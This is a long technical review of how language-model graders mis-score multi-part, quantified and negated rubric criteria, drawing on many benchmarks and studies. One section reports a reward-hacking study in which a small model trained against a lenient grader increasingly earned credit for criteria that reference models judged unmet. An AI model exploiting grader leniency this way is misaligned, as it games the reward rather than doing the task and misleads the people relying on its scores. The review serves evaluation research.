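If we plot the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted, each threshold gives one point, and the points form an ROC curve. Changing the threshold moves the grader along its curve. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 removes the one false pass and adds two false fails. Suppose instead that the grader detects the fault in the false claim it rated 0.85 and lowers its confidence to 0.20. At a threshold of 0.6, it would then accept four true claims and no false ones. This puts it on a higher curve, which means it has become better at telling true claims from false ones, not just stricter.

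Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash five versions of the prompt. In the basic version, they asked whether the evidence supports the claim. In the strict version, they told the model to accept a claim only if the evidence explicitly supports every part, and in the permissive version, they told it not to reject a claim for missing evidence alone. In the other two, they had the model first list the subclaims and check each one, then apply either the strict or the permissive rule.

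The five results lay along a single curve. From most permissive to strictest, the order was listing with the permissive rule, the permissive rule alone, the basic prompt, the strict rule alone, and listing with the strict rule. Listing the subclaims made Gemini more lenient under the permissive rule and stricter under the strict one, probably because each extra subclaim is another chance to fail when all of them need support, while a small subclaim on its own is seldom contradicted outright. Even with the strictest prompt, Gemini was worse at rejecting hard claims than ordinary false ones, and that prompt also made it wrongly fail more true claims.

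Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no special prompt, fell on the same curve, near where the strict prompts had moved Gemini. Liu and colleagues infer that the two models differ in how strict they are, not in how well they reason. This seems right for that pair but does not hold for all eight models. On tables, GPT-4o-mini accepted fewer true claims than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.5% against 75.0%) and also rejected fewer hard false ones (67.0% against 89.5%), so changing its threshold could not close both gaps.

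Retraining didn't raise the curve either. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the hard kind of claim, first on worked examples to imitate and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts. Both methods made it reject more claims in general without improving its reasoning. Liu and colleagues report this only briefly and give no error rates.

### Do the graders really skip parts?

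Skipping would lower accuracy on the hard claims, but so would anything else that made these claims harder. Also, a constraint is by definition less salient when checking it means combining evidence, so skipping the less salient parts and failing to combine evidence would cause errors on largely the same claims.

The three printed examples suggest that the hard claims are a mixture. Each claim takes something true of some cases and extends it to more. In the breast cancer example, a single line in the eligibility rules refutes the claim, so a model that accepts it has probably skipped something. In the chart example, one model beats another by about 0.15 at one noise level, and the claim falsely extends this lead to most noise levels. Checking that claim means comparing the models at many points, which makes it closer to an "every" requirement than to an "and".

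In the table example, the falsified statement is that configurations using a component called TVmax "consistently achieve the highest accuracy across all attention settings". The table covers three settings. TVmax has the best overall accuracy in two of them, and the third has no TVmax row. On that reading, the evidence is incomplete but does not contradict the statement. Full checking would still reject the statement, but accepting a claim built on it would be a much more forgivable mistake than overlooking "only Japanese women".

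The author who screened the claims could see the outline and the falsified statement, and so knew where each fault was supposed to be. Nobody measured how often a careful reader without that information would accept the same claims, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

Liu and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. They rewrote 50 ordinary false claims from each dataset in a longer, more formal style, and the models still rejected about as many as before. They also had Gemini rephrase 50 of the hard claims from each dataset, in case GPT-5-mini favored its own wording. The share of these claims that GPT-5-mini correctly rejected fell from 82% to 74% on tables, rose from 66% to 78% on charts, and did not change on trials, so there was no consistent bias toward its own wording.

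The most direct evidence for skipping comes from the models' written reasoning on clinical trials. A language-model judge scored how thoroughly the reasoning covered the constraints, from 0 to 100. GPT-5-mini's reasoning averaged 92.3 when it correctly rejected a hard claim and 64.3 when it wrongly accepted one. But two of the four scales behind this score describe poor reasoning partly as reasoning that ends in acceptance, so wrong acceptances would have scored lower anyway. The judge's scores also agreed only moderately with a human's (rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.53).

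### Multi-part criteria in rubrics

A criterion like "Gives the dose and names a side effect" could be easier to grade than these claims because it states both parts openly, while the hard claims were written to hide the bad part. It could also be harder, because a response usually fails such a criterion by leaving something out, and the grader has to notice the omission without a contradicting line to find.

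The most direct evidence on rubrics comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations. The researchers trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, using a grader's verdicts as the reward. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. At regular intervals, three frontier models graded the same responses. The researchers counted an error whenever the training grader newly gave credit for a criterion that all three frontier models judged unmet, and found 53,447 errors. GPT-5.4 described in one sentence why each had happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into categories.

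In 36.0% of the cases, the grader passed a compound criterion that the response met only in part. In nearly all of these (32.9% of the total), the response lacked one of the parts joined by "and", and in the rest it gave fewer items than the criterion required. In another 16.6% of the cases, the response made the main statement but left out the reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion also required. These criteria are arguably conjunctions too, which would bring the share to just over half. In the remaining cases, the grader credited something the response only implied, or accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the specific point.

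These errors occurred even though the grading prompt included the HealthBench rule that a criterion with several requirements is met only if all of them are met. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many errors as the weaker one, but each type of error, including false passes on requirements joined by "and", made up nearly the same share of the total.

As with RubricEval, these shares of the errors don't show that "and" makes a criterion harder to grade, because they don't account for how many of the criteria were compound. The category may also be inflated because GPT-5.4 was asked which "structural requirement" the grader had failed to enforce, and a missing part easily fits that description. The study counted only false passes, so it can't show whether the graders were too strict on other criteria joined by "and".

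The errors mattered for training. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader on medical questions, the small model increasingly earned credit that the reference models would not give. The three reference models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria at the start of training and 65% at the end.

### Proofs as long conjunctions

A mathematical proof is a conjunction on a larger scale, since it works only if every step it depends on is valid. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that one false assertion can make the whole argument unsound even when all the later steps are locally correct and nothing looks wrong.

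For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent competition problems, written by three leading models of the time. A solution counted as correct only if every step was correct. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were. When used as graders, the weaker models marked nearly every step correct. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, for example, accepted a general claim that the solution had proved at only one point, and a proof by cases that left out a case. Both appear to be single steps that met only part of what was required.

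Graders are also lenient with whole proofs. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), seven models graded more than 1,300 university-level proofs that experts had also scored. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer graders on 888 proofs with expert labels. The figures below are percentages.

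| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 29.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 35.0 |

These rates are probably worse than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs that another model had graded inconsistently across repeated attempts. The first four graders could well lie on one trade-off curve, with Claude at the lenient end. GPT-5.2 can't be on that curve, because it did worse than GPT-5.5 on both rates.

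Strict graders are more likely to wrongly reject work when many requirements must all be met. Suppose a grader wrongly objects to a valid step only 2% of the time, independently for each step. It will accept a valid 20-step proof with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of them it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a real error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) reports a small test in which a model that judged each proof as a whole caught 8 of 10 flawed proofs. A model that had to write out the justification for every step caught all 10 but failed to confirm 3 of the 11 valid proofs, including one that relied on a convention specialists in the field leave unstated.

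Some of these false fails may be errors in the labels. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that when GPT-5-mini or a stronger model rejected a proof labeled valid, it had usually found a serious error that the human labelers had missed.

A grader that objects to a harmless step can also reach the correct verdict by luck if the proof is flawed elsewhere. When Kong and colleagues also required the grader's explanation to match the experts', GPT-5.5's rate of correctly rejecting flawed proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. Liu and colleagues found the same problem when GPT-4o-mini checked its own answers to competition problems. It rejected 117 wrong answers but identified the actual mistake in just 30 of them.

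*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader built on OpenAI's o3 that was too harsh slightly more often than it was too lenient. It gave 12.2% of solutions more than one point too few and 10.8% more than one point too many. Some benchmarks also allow a proof to pass despite a bad step. The grading prompt in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) counts a solution as correct if it would earn at least 5 of 7 points, and the experts in Kong and colleagues' study distinguished fatal errors from errors that a small correction would fix. Under such rules, a grader that overlooks a small error has not necessarily passed a proof that should fail.

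Proofs are an imperfect guide to rubrics, because a grader may read every step and still not know enough mathematics to see which one is wrong. But GPT-5.5's results suggest that missing knowledge doesn't explain all of its grading mistakes. It evidently avoided structural errors, such as incomplete arguments, more reliably than it caught them. They accounted for only 2 of the 94 failures among its own proofs, but as a grader it passed 25 flawed proofs with errors of that kind.

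Kong and colleagues also found that training can improve both a grader's acceptance of valid proofs and its rejection of flawed ones. On 94 proofs kept out of the training data, Intern-S2-Preview-35B originally accepted 76.1% of valid proofs and rejected 51.6% of flawed ones. Rewarding it for correct verdicts changed these rates to 65.5% and 67.3%, mostly a shift toward rejection like the one Liu and colleagues reported. Rewarding sound explanations as well raised the rejection rate for flawed proofs to 72.1%. Adding more difficult proofs, most of them flawed, brought acceptance of valid proofs to 56.8% and rejection of flawed ones to 79.8%. The large gain came from adding about 1,200 flawed proofs that models had repaired using the experts' corrections, after which the grader accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of flawed ones.

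Finally, they ran the grader eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if it passed all eight times, which gave 79.4% and 85.0%. The training data included other proofs of the benchmark's problems, so the gains may be smaller on new problems. Still, the result shows that a trained grader can move to a higher curve, at least in a narrow field with expert corrections to learn from.

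## Lists, counts and requirements about every item

A grader applying a criterion such as "every citation has a date" has to find the citations itself, whereas a written proof sets out the steps to check in order. Overlooking a citation is as serious an error as misjudging one.

*ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes requirements of this kind by the part of the response they apply to, what to count there, and which counts are allowed. To check a request for ten titles of eight words each, a grader has to find all the titles, however the response marks them, then count them and count the words in each. The table shows what some common forms require.

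| Requirement | Complete check | Shortcut that gives a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Every citation has a date | Find all the citations and check each one | Checking the first few and assuming that the rest are the same |
| Names at least three of the following six risks | Look for the listed risks until three turn up | Counting one risk twice, or counting a risk that is not on the list |
| Makes exactly five recommendations | Find all the recommendations and count them | Stopping at five, or trusting a heading that promises five |
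| Cites only peer-reviewed studies | Check the status of every cited work | Finding several peer-reviewed studies |
| Most of the cited studies are trials | Count the trials and the other studies | Seeing several trials and assuming a majority |

"Exactly five" means "at least five" and "at most five". A grader that finds five recommendations has confirmed "at least five", but it must check the whole response to rule out a sixth. "Most" means more than half, so if most of 40 studies must be trials, at least 21 must be. The grader can stop counting at the 21st trial only if it already knows that there are 40 studies.

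The word "only" can lead a grader to check the wrong place. "Only the appendix gives dosages" means that every dosage is in the appendix, so any violation must be somewhere else. A grader that finds dosages in the appendix still has to check the rest of the document.

### Forty citations

Suppose a report has 40 citations and one of them lacks a date. If the undated citation is equally likely to be anywhere, a grader that checks the first ten and generalizes will pass the report 75% of the time. With three undated citations, it will still pass it 41% of the time.

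A grader that checks all 40 can make two kinds of mistake. If it spots a single bad citation 90% of the time, and makes no other errors, 10% of such faulty reports pass. If it also wrongly faults each good citation 1% of the time, independently, a report with 40 good citations passes with probability

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about a third of clean reports fail. As with flawed proofs, a false alarm can also produce the right verdict by luck, so with both kinds of error only about 6.8% of the faulty reports pass. The grader's balanced accuracy is then only 80%, although it is right about 99% of good citations and 90% of bad ones.

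For no more than 5% of clean reports to fail, the grader could wrongly fault only about one good citation in 800. This assumes the errors are independent, but a grader that misreads a citation style may object to every citation in one report and to none in the next. If errors always clustered this way, only 1% of clean reports would fail. Real graders are probably somewhere between fully independent and fully clustered errors.

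### When one item is enough

"Cites at least one randomized trial" is much easier to confirm. If a report cites four trials and the grader has an independent 90% chance of recognizing each, the grader will miss all four in only about one of every 10,000 such reports. Once it has recognized one, mistakes about the other citations don't matter.

When the report cites no trial, the grader again has to judge every citation correctly. It could mistake any of the 40 for a trial, such as an observational study or a review of trials. If it makes this mistake with 1% of citations, about a third of these reports pass. The arithmetic is the same as for "every", but the errors are false passes instead of false fails.

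Some grading prompts are meant to exclude near matches. In *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, a response gets credit for a checklist item only if it states the conclusion completely and links it to the right entity. A mention that is vague or leaves out a qualifier gets no credit. *Mr.LHDR* does not compare the grader's verdicts with human ones, so it is unclear how well the rule works.

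For a criterion such as "at least three of the following six", the risk of wrongly passing a response depends on how close the response comes to three. Suppose a grader wrongly credits each missing item 5% of the time, independently. A response that names two of the six needs only one wrong credit to pass, which happens about 19% of the time. A response that names none needs three, which happens about 0.2% of the time. A test set with few responses near the threshold will therefore make a grader look better at counting than it is. With "every", a response that has a single exception is always one wrong credit away from passing.

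### Understanding the words

A grader could fail these criteria because it misunderstands "every", or because it understands the word but doesn't search the whole text. *Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) tested understanding in a task that required almost no searching. It gave seven open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters 100 scenarios, each about a group of four to ten members. In one, someone had drawn five hearts on a card, and three were red and two were not. The models had to say whether "All the hearts were red" was true, false or neither.

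When the group was mixed, every model was right on at least 96% of the "all" sentences and at least 99% of the "not all" sentences. These are small models by current standards, so a misunderstanding of "all" is unlikely to explain many errors by frontier graders. But the models only had to judge whether a sentence followed from counts they were given, and a grader usually has to count the items itself.

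The models were less reliable when the sentence had a plural but no "all". Linguists generally hold that "The hearts were red" is neither true nor false when some of the hearts are red and some are not. The models accepted such sentences 25% of the time when all but one member had the property, and 9% of the time when about half did. People tolerate exceptions in this way too. "Every citation includes a date" is therefore a clearer criterion than "citations include dates", which leaves room for doubt about a single undated citation.

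Telling a small model to go through the items one by one can make it less accurate. When Nakshbandi and colleagues had the models list each member before answering, the accuracy of DeepSeek's 7B model fell from 96% to 56% on "all" sentences and from 100% to 11% on "not all" sentences. Most of the other models scored about the same as before on these sentences.

In logic, "some" means "some and possibly all", but people often take it as "some but not all", as *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) explains. In the hearts test, two models that reasoned step by step rejected "some" about 15% of the time when every member had the property. A grader that did the same with the criterion "labels some of its preprints" would fail a report that labeled all of them.

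That test did not cover "most" or "few". Standard entailment tests do include "most". According to *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025), typical items check that "most students passed" entails "some students passed" but not the reverse. The evidence on "few" is older and a poor guide to current graders. *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2023) discusses inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Earlier work had reported this for words like "few".

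The meaning of "few" also depends on the context. It means fewer than some small number, so a grader can't give a definite verdict on "contains few errors" until someone supplies that number. A grading prompt can supply it. For example, the prompt in *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) gives full credit for "various" or "multiple types" if the response names at least two specific types, and half credit if it names one.

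Exact numbers cause less disagreement about meaning. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026), people judged six ways of asking for a particular count, and at least 90% of the judgments for each wording took it to mean exactly that number. Wording still affected how well models complied when writing. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept to a range of 8 to 12 words 73.7% of the time when the prompt stated the range positively, but 49.3% of the time when the wording was based on "avoid". Nobody has shown that wording affects graders in the same way.

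### Searching a long text

Models have much more trouble when they must find and count the items themselves. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, joined many short texts from ten classification datasets into one long document and asked questions such as how many of the texts belonged to a given class. The individual texts were easy to classify, and a numerical answer earned partial credit if it was close. Most models still scored below 50% when the document reached 128,000 tokens.

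Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct class next to each text to test whether misclassification was causing the models' errors. This raised the scores of four models by 0.8 to 10.9 points. The gains were not consistently larger in longer documents, so most of the difficulty came from finding the relevant texts and adding them up. A grader may likewise recognize an undated citation whenever it looks at one and still give the wrong verdict on the report.

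In another part of the benchmark, models counted events such as dice rolls in transcripts of a role-playing game, which averaged 55,000 tokens per episode. GPT-5 scored about 16 points lower when it used a search tool for up to five steps than when it read the transcript directly. Search suits criteria that say "at least one" better than those that say "every" or "exactly five", which require the grader to find every relevant item.

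More reasoning did not reliably help either. A high reasoning setting improved GPT-5-nano's scores on shorter documents but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro used up its output limit on 45% of the questions without giving an answer, and GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of them. A grading program needs a rule for such cases. Peng and colleagues, for example, assigned a random verdict whenever they could not extract one from a grader's output.

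Oolong tests question answering, and its results may not carry over to grading. Producing an exact total is harder than judging an "every" requirement, which a single exception can prove false. The reports and coding logs in RuVerBench are also much shorter, on average, than Oolong's longest documents. The models in these comparisons date from 2025. The results are most relevant to "exactly" and "most" in long logs, where the grader must count.

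### Graders tested on counts and single exceptions

Wen and colleagues tested graders directly on 5,350 requirements about length, format and wording. Some applied to the whole response, some to every sentence or paragraph, and some only to certain parts. Two people judged whether the response met each requirement, and a third resolved disagreements. The responses violated 34% of the requirements, so a grader that always returned "met" would have been right 66% of the time.

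Each grader worked either alone or with a small program to count or extract items, which it wrote either before or after reading the response. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Grader | Alone | Program written in advance | Program written for the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 88.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 86.7 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.3 | 92.2 | 93.5 |

A program written for the specific response removed about a third of Qwen3-32B's errors but only about a sixth of GPT-OSS-120B's, apparently because the weaker grader made more errors by miscounting. A program written in advance helped less, probably because one written to find numbered titles will miss titles in bold. These accuracy figures don't separate "every" from "exactly", or false passes from false fails. They also concern things a program can count, whereas checking that "every claim has a source"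 also requires judging meaning.

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on whether graders tend to be too lenient or too strict. Graders labeled 653 requirements as met, partly met or not met. Human annotators had labeled 555 of them as met, so always answering "met" would have been 85.0% accurate. The most accurate grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 85.8%. Graders labeled partly met requirements as met more often than as partly met. If a report had to date every citation and dated 38 of 40, the requirement would naturally count as partly met, and a grader that labeled it as met would give a false pass. But the benchmark has only 33 partly met requirements, of many kinds, so it can't show how often this happens with counts.

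Whether a grader spots an exception can depend heavily on what the exception looks like. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of graders that review agents' records, added one invented sentence to an agent's otherwise proper reply. The grader caught one wording, an apology involving a voucher, 8 times out of 8, but caught the other three wordings once in 42 attempts. It was reviewing the agent's whole procedure and had no separate criterion that every statement in the reply must be true, which may have made it less likely to catch the invented sentence. Still, the result shows why a single detection rate, like the 90% in the citation example, can be misleading, since a grader could catch nearly every missing date and hardly any wrong ones.

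### Two readings of "every reviewer read a paper"

A grader can find every item and still apply the wrong requirement if the criterion is ambiguous. "Every reviewer read a paper" may mean that each reviewer read some paper, possibly a different one each time, or that there is one paper that all of them read:

- ∀y [Reviewer(y) → ∃x (Paper(x) ∧ Read(y, x))]
- ∃x [Paper(x) ∧ ∀y (Reviewer(y) → Read(y, x))]

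If three reviewers each read a different paper, the first formula is true and the second is false. If all the reviewers read the same paper, both are true. A grader that uses the looser reading will therefore give false passes if the author meant the stricter one.

In *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024) tested whether models choose the reading that people prefer. They collected 153 ambiguous sentences for which at least 75% of people agreed on the more likely reading, then asked models to choose between two statements that each fit only one reading. GPT-4 chose the preferred reading 98% of the time, compared with 90% for a separate group of people. When the ambiguous sentence was removed, GPT-4 still chose the expected statement 75% of the time, evidently because that statement was more plausible on its own. GPT-4 was 96% accurate on a larger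 set of 837 sentences, which it had helped to write.

When Kamath and colleagues turned a sample of more evenly balanced sentences into true-or-false questions about their meaning, GPT-4 averaged only 64%. This format is closer to a grader's verdict, but the sentences were also harder, so the drop doesn't show that a binary verdict causes the errors.

Whether a model interprets "a" and "every" as people do can depend on their order. In *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, Fang, Li and Cong (2025) found that for "Every child climbed a tree", most of their models favored a different tree for each child, as people do. For "A child climbed every tree", most models favored different children for different trees, whereas people favored a single child. The models were old and small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and they weren't grading. Someone writing a criterion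 can avoid the ambiguity with "every reviewer read at least one paper" or "all the reviewers read the same paper".

### Lists that may be examples or requirements

The criterion "Mentions the main risks (bleeding, infection, scarring)" is ambiguous. The listed items could be examples, risks that the response must include, or the only risks that it may mention. Under the HealthBench convention, phrases like "such as" mark a list as examples, but brackets or a colon don't show whether the items are examples.

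| The response mentions | Examples | All required | These and no others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding and infection | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Bleeding, infection, scarring and nerve damage | Met | Met | Not met |
| Nerve damage and blood clots | Met | Not met | Not met |

Two graders could agree about everything in the response and still return different verdicts. The disagreement would look like a grading error, but the criterion's wording would be the cause. Writing "all of the following", "at least two of the following" or "only the following" in the criterion would prevent it.

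"At least two of the following" means that only the listed items count, so a response gets no credit for an unlisted risk such as nerve damage, even if it is a real risk of the operation. A grader with some medical knowledge may count it anyway. The grader may also count "bleeding" and "hemorrhage" as two risks instead of one.

If a criterion such as "names all the main risks" doesn't list the risks, grading it requires knowledge of what a complete answer would contain. The prompt in *What Users Leave Unsaid* forbids outside knowledge, yet for words such as "all" and "complete" it gives full credit when completeness is "explicit" and half credit when it is implied. A grader could take this to mean that a response earns full credit by calling its own list complete. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made a similar mistake in the study by Peng and colleagues when it accepted a report's stated date range.

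### Requirements with nothing to apply to

A report with no citations vacuously meets both "every citation has a date" and "cites only peer-reviewed studies", because it has no citation that could break either requirement. It does not meet "most citations have dates", even though that sounds looser than "every citation has a date", because zero is not more than half of zero.

In ordinary English, a claim about every item often assumes that there is at least one. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* gives the example that "all students failed the course" entails "a student failed the course", which holds only if there were students. A grader that reads "every" this way would fail the report without citations.

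Grading instructions may not settle whether a rule about every item is met when there are no items. Peng and colleagues told their annotators that "met" requires affirmative evidence, and that seeing no violation is not enough. Their prompt for coding logs defines success as clearly following a rule, and failure as violating it or not following it when it should apply. If an agent deletes no files, a rule about every file it deletes fits neither definition.

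A scoring rule can also accidentally give credit for an empty case. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which tests models on detecting money laundering, checks whether an answer names the structural signs behind its conclusion. The original check automatically passed any non-blank answer that called a case benign, even if it named no signs. A revised version requires at least two kinds of sign whatever the conclusion.

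Under strict logic, a response can meet a criterion about every item by including no such items. A report with no citations meets the criterion "every citation has a date", so an author who wants dated citations also needs a criterion that the report cites at least one source.

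## Negated requirements and penalty items

Rubric authors may call three kinds of criteria "negative". A prohibition requires something to be absent, as in "does not recommend antibiotics". A negated wording expresses an ordinary requirement indirectly, so "does not end without saying when to see a doctor" means "says when to see a doctor". A penalty item describes a fault, so a good response should get the verdict "not met".

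A grader can judge the facts correctly and still return the opposite verdict on a negated requirement or penalty item. Suppose a user with a cold asks for advice. The response recommends rest, tells the user to see a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days, and never mentions antibiotics.

| Criterion | Type | Correct verdict | How the verdict gets reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not recommend antibiotics (+5) | Prohibition | Met | The grader finds no recommendation and returns "not met" |
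| Does not end without saying when to see a doctor (+5) | Negated wording | Met | The grader finds the advice, takes it for what the "not" forbids, and returns "not met" |
| Recommends antibiotics (−5) | Penalty item | Not met | The grader approves of the response and returns "met" |

Each mistake lowers this response's score by 5 points. The same mistakes would raise the score of a response that did recommend antibiotics, since it would pass the prohibition and escape the penalty. These are polarity errors, in which the grader confuses affirming something with denying it. Graders have similar accuracy on inclusion and exclusion criteria in RubricEval, but that benchmark contains only disputed cases, so it doesn't show how common these errors are.

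### One rule in four wordings

Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, varied the wording of a rule while keeping its meaning fixed. They defined 12 criteria for a counselor in an emotional-support conversation and wrote each in four ways. Slightly shortened, the versions of one criterion are:

- Affirmative: the counselor summarizes the conversation in the final turn.
- Negated: the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing the conversation.
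- Conditional: if the client has not said that no summary is needed, the counselor summarizes the conversation in the final turn.
- Exception: the counselor summarizes the conversation in the final turn. This does not apply if the client has said that no summary is needed.

The affirmative and negated versions mean the same thing, and so do the conditional and exception versions. If a grader gives different verdicts on two versions with the same meaning, at least one verdict is wrong, and we can detect this error without knowing the correct verdict.

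Han and Kim wrote every version in Korean and in English. Six inexpensive models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google applied them to 60 real conversations, translated into Korean, and to 144 short constructed cases. The models could answer "met", "violated" or "not applicable". The table shows how well models from different companies agreed on the constructed cases, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance.

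| Wording | Korean criteria | English criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Negated | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Conditional | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Exception | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Agreement averaged 0.687 with Korean criteria and 0.745 with English ones across both sets of conversations and all four wordings. The odds of a disagreement were 5.6 times as high for the three more complicated wordings as for the affirmative one.

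Individual graders also contradicted themselves, giving different verdicts on the affirmative and negated versions in 14.1% of cases in Korean and 12.1% in English. They did the same on the conditional and exception versions in 14.9% of cases in Korean and 11.0% in English. A contradiction means at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, so a contradiction rate of 12% implies an average error rate of at least 6%. On the constructed cases with Korean criteria, the contradiction rate ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano. Most models gave nearly the same verdicts when a request was repeated, so chance variation explains only part of the contradictions.

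Some of the contradictions may be defensible, because not all the pairs are exactly equivalent. For example, one rule requires the counselor to ask about the client's situation before giving the first piece of advice, and its negated version forbids giving that advice without having asked. A counselor who neither asks nor advises hasn't broken the negated rule, but hasn't asked the question the original rule requires. A switch between "met" and "not applicable" also counts as a contradiction here, though many scoring rules would treat the two alike.

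All 12 negated versions are double negatives built on "does not … without". The results therefore show problems with convoluted wording and provide little evidence about plain prohibitions such as "does not recommend antibiotics". These problems occurred mainly in certain sentences. With Korean criteria, agreement on the negated version was −0.05 for the closing summary and 0.11 for recommending professional help, but for seven of the 12 criteria, agreement differed little between the languages. Each of these figures is based on only 12 cases.

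For the closing summary, models contradicted themselves in Korean but not in English 25 times. In 23 of those cases, the verdict on the Korean negated version differed from the others. In one case, the counselor's last turn summarized the conversation, and Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly returned "met" for three of the versions. For the Korean negated version it returned "violated", explaining that the counselor had summarized the conversation. The grader had found the right evidence but applied the rule backwards. A reviewer who checked only whether the explanation described the conversation correctly would have missed the error.

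In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim report a similar mismatch, in which a grader's explanation correctly identified a failure but its verdict was "met". One grading prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) asks for a short reason that agrees with the verdict. This instruction might make mismatches rarer, but a grader could also comply by inventing a reason to fit a wrong verdict.

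Requiring a reason before the verdict raised agreement in the Korean study from 0.55 to 0.64 with Korean criteria and from 0.71 to 0.78 with English ones. Adding one example conversation that satisfies the rule and one that violates it raised agreement on the negated versions from 0.51 to 0.56 in Korean and from 0.78 to 0.85 in English. Neither change closed the gap between the languages.

The conditional and exception versions were ambiguous in 36 of the constructed cases, where the client only hinted at the situation that suspends the rule. A client might say "I think it's all clear to me now" without declining a summary. On a literal reading the counselor must still summarize, but the writer of the criterion meant the hint to count. The share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranged from 43% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with Korean criteria to 92% for GPT-5.4 nano with English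 criteria. Neither reading is plainly wrong, so a rubric author who wants a particular one has to specify whether a hint is enough.

Claude drafted the criteria and the constructed cases and translated the conversations. No person reviewed this material before the experiment. Two of the six graders were Claude models, so Sonnet 5.5's low contradiction rate may partly reflect familiarity with text from a related model.

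### Asking a question and its opposite

In *NEGT2IBENCH*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect among image graders. Their benchmark tests whether image generators obey prompts such as "a photo of a non-wooden bench". To choose a scoring method, they had people label 600 generated images, then compared the majority label for each image with the answers of eight vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures.

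Each model answered a yes-or-no question about every object and every requirement in the prompt. For the bench, the affirmative question is whether it is wooden, and the right answer for a correct image is "no". The negated question is whether it is non-wooden, and the right answer is "yes". Elfatairy and colleagues ran the test once with each form, keeping all other questions the same.

All eight graders agreed less with people when the wording was negated. The six that had been trained to follow instructions lost between 7.8 and 18.8 points of kappa (on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). Kappa fell even for the largest of them, from 74.3 to 66.5 for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 69.5 to 52.6 for InternVL3.5-38B.

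The direction of the errors depended on the model. The table covers only the negated requirements. A false pass means the grader accepted a wooden bench, and a false fail means it rejected one made of another material. In each cell, the first percentage is for the affirmative question and the second is for the negated one.

| Grader | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20.0 → 42.4 | 19.3 → 14.5 |
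| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.0 → 63.6 | 29.3 → 8.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 12.0 → 56.8 | 33.7 → 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.8 → 4.4 | 7.8 → 73.6 |

Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B answered "yes" to most negated questions whether or not the picture met the requirement. Qwen3-VL-32B also erred more often toward "yes", though less strongly, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly answered "no". Simply ignoring the "non-" would have increased both false passes and false fails, but none of the four graders showed both increases. The negated wording seems to have made them default to one answer.

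Elfatairy and colleagues also compared each model's two answers about the same requirement. A bench is either wooden or not, so the answer should change between the two questions. It changed for 77.5% of the requirements with Qwen3-VL-32B and for 40.7% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They calculated a finer measure from the probability that the model gave to "yes" under each wording:

complementarity error = | *p*(affirmative) + *p*(negated) − 1 |

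A model that gives "wooden" a probability of 0.8 should give "non-wooden" 0.2, for an error of zero. If it gives both 0.8, the error is 0.6. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average error of 0.589.

This test needs no human labels, but it only detects inconsistency, and a model can change its answer and be wrong both times. VQAScore changed its answers most often (80.0%), but it was right about only 61% of the negated requirements even with the affirmative question.

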